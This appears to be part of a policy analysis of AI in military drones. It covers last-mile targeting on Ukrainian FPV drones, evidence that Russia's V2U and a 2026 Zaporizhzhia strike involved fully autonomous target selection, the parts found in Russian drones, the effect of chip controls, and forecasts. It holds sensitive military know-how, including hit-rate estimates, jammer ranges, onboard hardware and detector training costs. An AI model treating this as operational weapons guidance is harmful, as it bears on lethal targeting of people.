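Miller and Lohn urge governments and companies to set minimum performance standards for each use, but they don't propose numbers. A COCO score would be a poor basis for these standards because it averages accuracy across 80 kinds of object, including umbrellas and handbags, whereas a military drone may need to recognise only a few kinds of vehicle, often from far above.

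## What does the brief imply for autonomous weapons, rival armies and forecasts?

Miller and Lohn argue that a detector that makes many mistakes may still help the operator of a military drone, but may be unacceptable for identifying enemy forces without direct human oversight. They think the open-source detectors of 2022 would not have been reliable enough for automatic targeting, even with fine-tuning.

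The accuracy a detector needs also depends on where it is used. Suppose it flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles. Over a town with 2 military trucks and 50 civilian vehicles, it will flag an average of 1.8 military trucks and 2.5 civilian vehicles, so most of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. Over a stretch of the front line with 10 military trucks and 1 civilian car, more than 99% will be military. A minimum standard would therefore have to specify the place as well as the task.

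### Last-mile targeting

Most of the AI on Ukraine's small attack drones relies on a person to identify the target. These are mainly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. With last-mile targeting, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the video link works, and the drone keeps flying at it even if jamming then cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, published in October 2025, compares this to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera.

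Cheap hardware is enough because the pilot has already chosen the target. The software only has to find the same object in the next frame, which looks almost identical to the last one, without identifying what it is, and it only has to do this for a short time. Portable Russian jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and a drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 14 seconds. Simple trackers can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow or under trees, so newer ones use small neural networks to recognise it again. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module of this kind for about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, while Steckler gives a price of $300 per drone.

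CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimated in March 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate comes from interviews in which several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but CSIS describes no trial comparing similar attacks with and without the guidance. Companies that sell guidance also have an interest in reporting a high number. The founder of one such company, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's preliminary results showed a similar rise, from 20% to 80%.

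CSIS's numbers are at least consistent with each other. It says that destroying a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. At a 75% success rate, a hit takes 1.3 drones on average, and at 12% it takes just over eight. But the gain depends heavily on the pilot. CSIS says highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the guidance, so their improvement would be roughly twofold, compared with fivefold for an average pilot.

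Reaching the target is also an imprecise measure of success. CSIS says that a guided drone will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily the tank's weak spot. Even so, some strikes may depend on AI guidance. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it.

Russia has put similar guidance on the Molniya, a winged attack drone made of foam and plywood that initially cost about $300. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that every mass-produced version now has it. The software follows a moving object that the operator has picked, without classifying it. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancet drones, which cost around $50,000 each.

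### Has anyone used full autonomy?

A fully autonomous weapon finds, chooses and attacks a target without human involvement after launch. In March 2025, CSIS said autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the AI was not good enough. That October, the Kyiv Independent still considered full autonomy "well out of reach", partly because small drones cannot carry enough computing power for life-and-death decisions. Azhnyuk told the newspaper that one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was a different challenge. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still needed at least one human pilot.

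Bondar disagrees about one Russian drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. She judges that Russia has likely used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Her best evidence is that the V2Us Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, whereas those from June and July had modems for the mobile phone network. Nobody could have steered the later drones in flight or approved their targets. The V2U carries one of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules and reportedly runs the old YOLOv5 object detector.

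A missing modem doesn't prove that software chose the targets, because a drone without a link could fly to a preset point. Bondar also cites a reported incident from May 2025, in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But this happened before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator may have been involved. TechRadar notes that the V2U's classification as AI-enabled comes only from Ukrainian intelligence and has no independent confirmation.

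More direct evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station on 6 July 2026. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, human operators sent the drone towards the station, but investigators said it appeared to choose its final target on its own. Experts suspect that propane tanks or other objects there matched something its software had learned to recognise. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin in the wreckage, with unencrypted recognition software they could read.

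Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says experts believe the three were the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop. If Bondar is right about the V2U, there may have been earlier such deaths.

Ukraine may have used full autonomy even earlier. In June 2026, several outlets picked up a New Scientist story that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) is about that article, published on 10 June. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. According to Kokhanovskyy, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a mode that let them attack on their own. Piloted drones inspected the area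 afterwards, and the ten were judged to have hit a truck and a couple of soldiers.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar. The journal still treated it as unconfirmed in August. SOFX, a military news site, reports that Ukrainian rules require a human to verify the target before any strike, and that the defence ministry did not comment. The public evidence is therefore one manufacturer's account, and the deaths were inferred from a later look at the scene.

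Other systems divide the decision between people and software. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes Ukrainian missions in which a person marks the area to attack, and a small group of drones then determines which of them will strike and when. Whether that counts as full autonomy depends on how much choice of target the area leaves the drones, since a person who marks an area containing a single bunker has effectively chosen the target.

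### Facts or standards?

Some of this disagreement is about facts. If the later V2Us flew with no link and picked their own targets, Steckler's claim that all unmanned systems need a pilot is wrong, unless launching a drone counts as piloting it.

Mostly, though, the two sides apply different standards. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a vehicle would qualify, even if it chose its targets badly. The Kyiv Independent and Steckler are more interested in whether a drone can distinguish combatants from civilians and whether an army could rely on it at scale.

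Bondar's statements are compatible with both positions. She told the Kyiv Independent in October 2025 that Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody had found a way to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. Six months later she concluded that the V2U was probably fully autonomous. Both statements can be true if Russia is using a drone that often can't identify whom it is attacking.

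Weak onboard computing limits how well a drone can choose its targets much more than whether it can attack by itself. Miller and Lohn's warning about unsupervised identification still looks right, but it is a judgement about what armies should accept. An army that accepts many wrong targets can make do with an old detector and a module built for civilian robots.

The harm from targeting errors also depends on where the drone flies. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones select their own targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities. Near the front, where there are far fewer civilians, the same error rate would harm fewer of them, though the drone could still attack its own side.

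### Rival armies and chip controls

Russia's use of the V2U, as Bondar describes it, fits Miller and Lohn's point that some adversaries will tolerate worse performance. Miller and Lohn also argue that a country that cannot make or buy the most powerful data-centre chips may still be able to compete on the battlefield, where drones and vehicles use smaller chips.

Bondar's count of parts from Russian drones supports this argument, with some caveats. She selected 705 drone parts relevant to onboard AI from a Ukrainian military intelligence database of components recovered from Russian weapons.

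| Type of part | Number | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Chinese companies account for less than 9% of the parts. The table sorts parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, so that share doesn't include Western chips shipped through China. Bondar describes China as the main route by which such chips still reach Russia.

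The count is a poor guide to how much AI Russia has fielded. It includes every processor that could theoretically support AI, and counts a weak chip the same as a Jetson. Bondar mentions Jetson hardware from the V2U, the long-range Shahed-136 and a ZALA reconnaissance drone. Still, Russia can clearly get these modules despite sanctions. Steckler says it buys them through grey-market supply chains, and Semafor notes that the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not on sale in Russia but was available from resellers.

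This evidence concerns controls on small chips, whereas Miller and Lohn were writing about data-centre chips. A perfectly enforced ban on the H100 would not stop anyone from buying a Jetson. Russia is also an imperfect test of what happens without data-centre chips, because it has obtained some. Bondar cites 2024 reports that Indian companies had shipped it servers containing $300 million worth of NVIDIA chips.

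One argument for restricting data-centre chips is that armies need them to train the models their drones use. For object detectors, this argument is weak. Suppose a developer trains the large YOLOv7 on 100,000 pictures, going through the whole set 300 times. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per picture as inference:

100,000 × 300 × 3 × 843 billion ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

A single V100 would need about 29 days to train this model at 30 trillion operations per second, the speed it reached when running the model. Developers usually train many versions, but a few dozen old cards would be enough, and fine-tuning a ready-made detector takes much less work.

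Chip controls probably matter more for intelligence and planning, where armies can use much larger models. The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, helps staff find and process targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from under 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

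These figures measure speed rather than accuracy, and faster processing does not necessarily win wars. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If Maven can process 5,000 targets a day, something other than processing speed now limits the number of strikes. Steckler notes that the US has struggled to achieve favourable strategic results with the bombing.

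A country with few data-centre chips would find it harder to train such models or run them for thousands of staff. T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025) reports that Russia is behind in supercomputing and language models, and Bondar says the Russian government acknowledges in its national AI strategy that it has limited access to advanced computing. But Russia adapts models that Western and Chinese developers have released for anyone to download, such as Llama and DeepSeek, so it doesn't have to train its own from scratch. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Chip controls are therefore more likely to limit how widely Russia can use these tools than to keep them out of its headquarters.

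### Forecasts

A forecast of military AI should start with where the model will run. A headquarters with a data centre can use a better language model as soon as someone connects it to the software there. A small drone can't use a better model until developers shrink it or chips improve. That took less than four years for processing live video with the accuracy of the large YOLOv7, an object-detection model, and it hasn't happened yet for models that reason about a whole scene.

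Better hardware elsewhere can also make a small drone's job easier. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which the V-BAT, a million-dollar reconnaissance drone, photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone. The attack drone then had to find that particular car, which is much easier than deciding which car to attack. Rain on its camera still sent it off course for about 20 minutes.

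Hardware is only one of the obstacles to military AI in the United States. Steckler sorts them into eight groups, and limits on size, weight and power are one item in the technical group. The other groups are culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. In 2023, the Pentagon set out to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones, mostly a model that costs about $100,000 each. Steckler blames much of the shortfall on how the Pentagon funds and selects weapons.

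He expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, and Ukraine's experience supports this. In 2024, Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. By October 2025, the Kyiv Independent was describing AI as fairly standard on FPV drones.

Forecasts can also be too cautious. In March 2025, CSIS attributed the absence of autonomous weapons to immature technology. Within eight months, Ukrainians were recovering V2U drones that no operator could have controlled. Drones still could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and if Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia fielded it without that ability.
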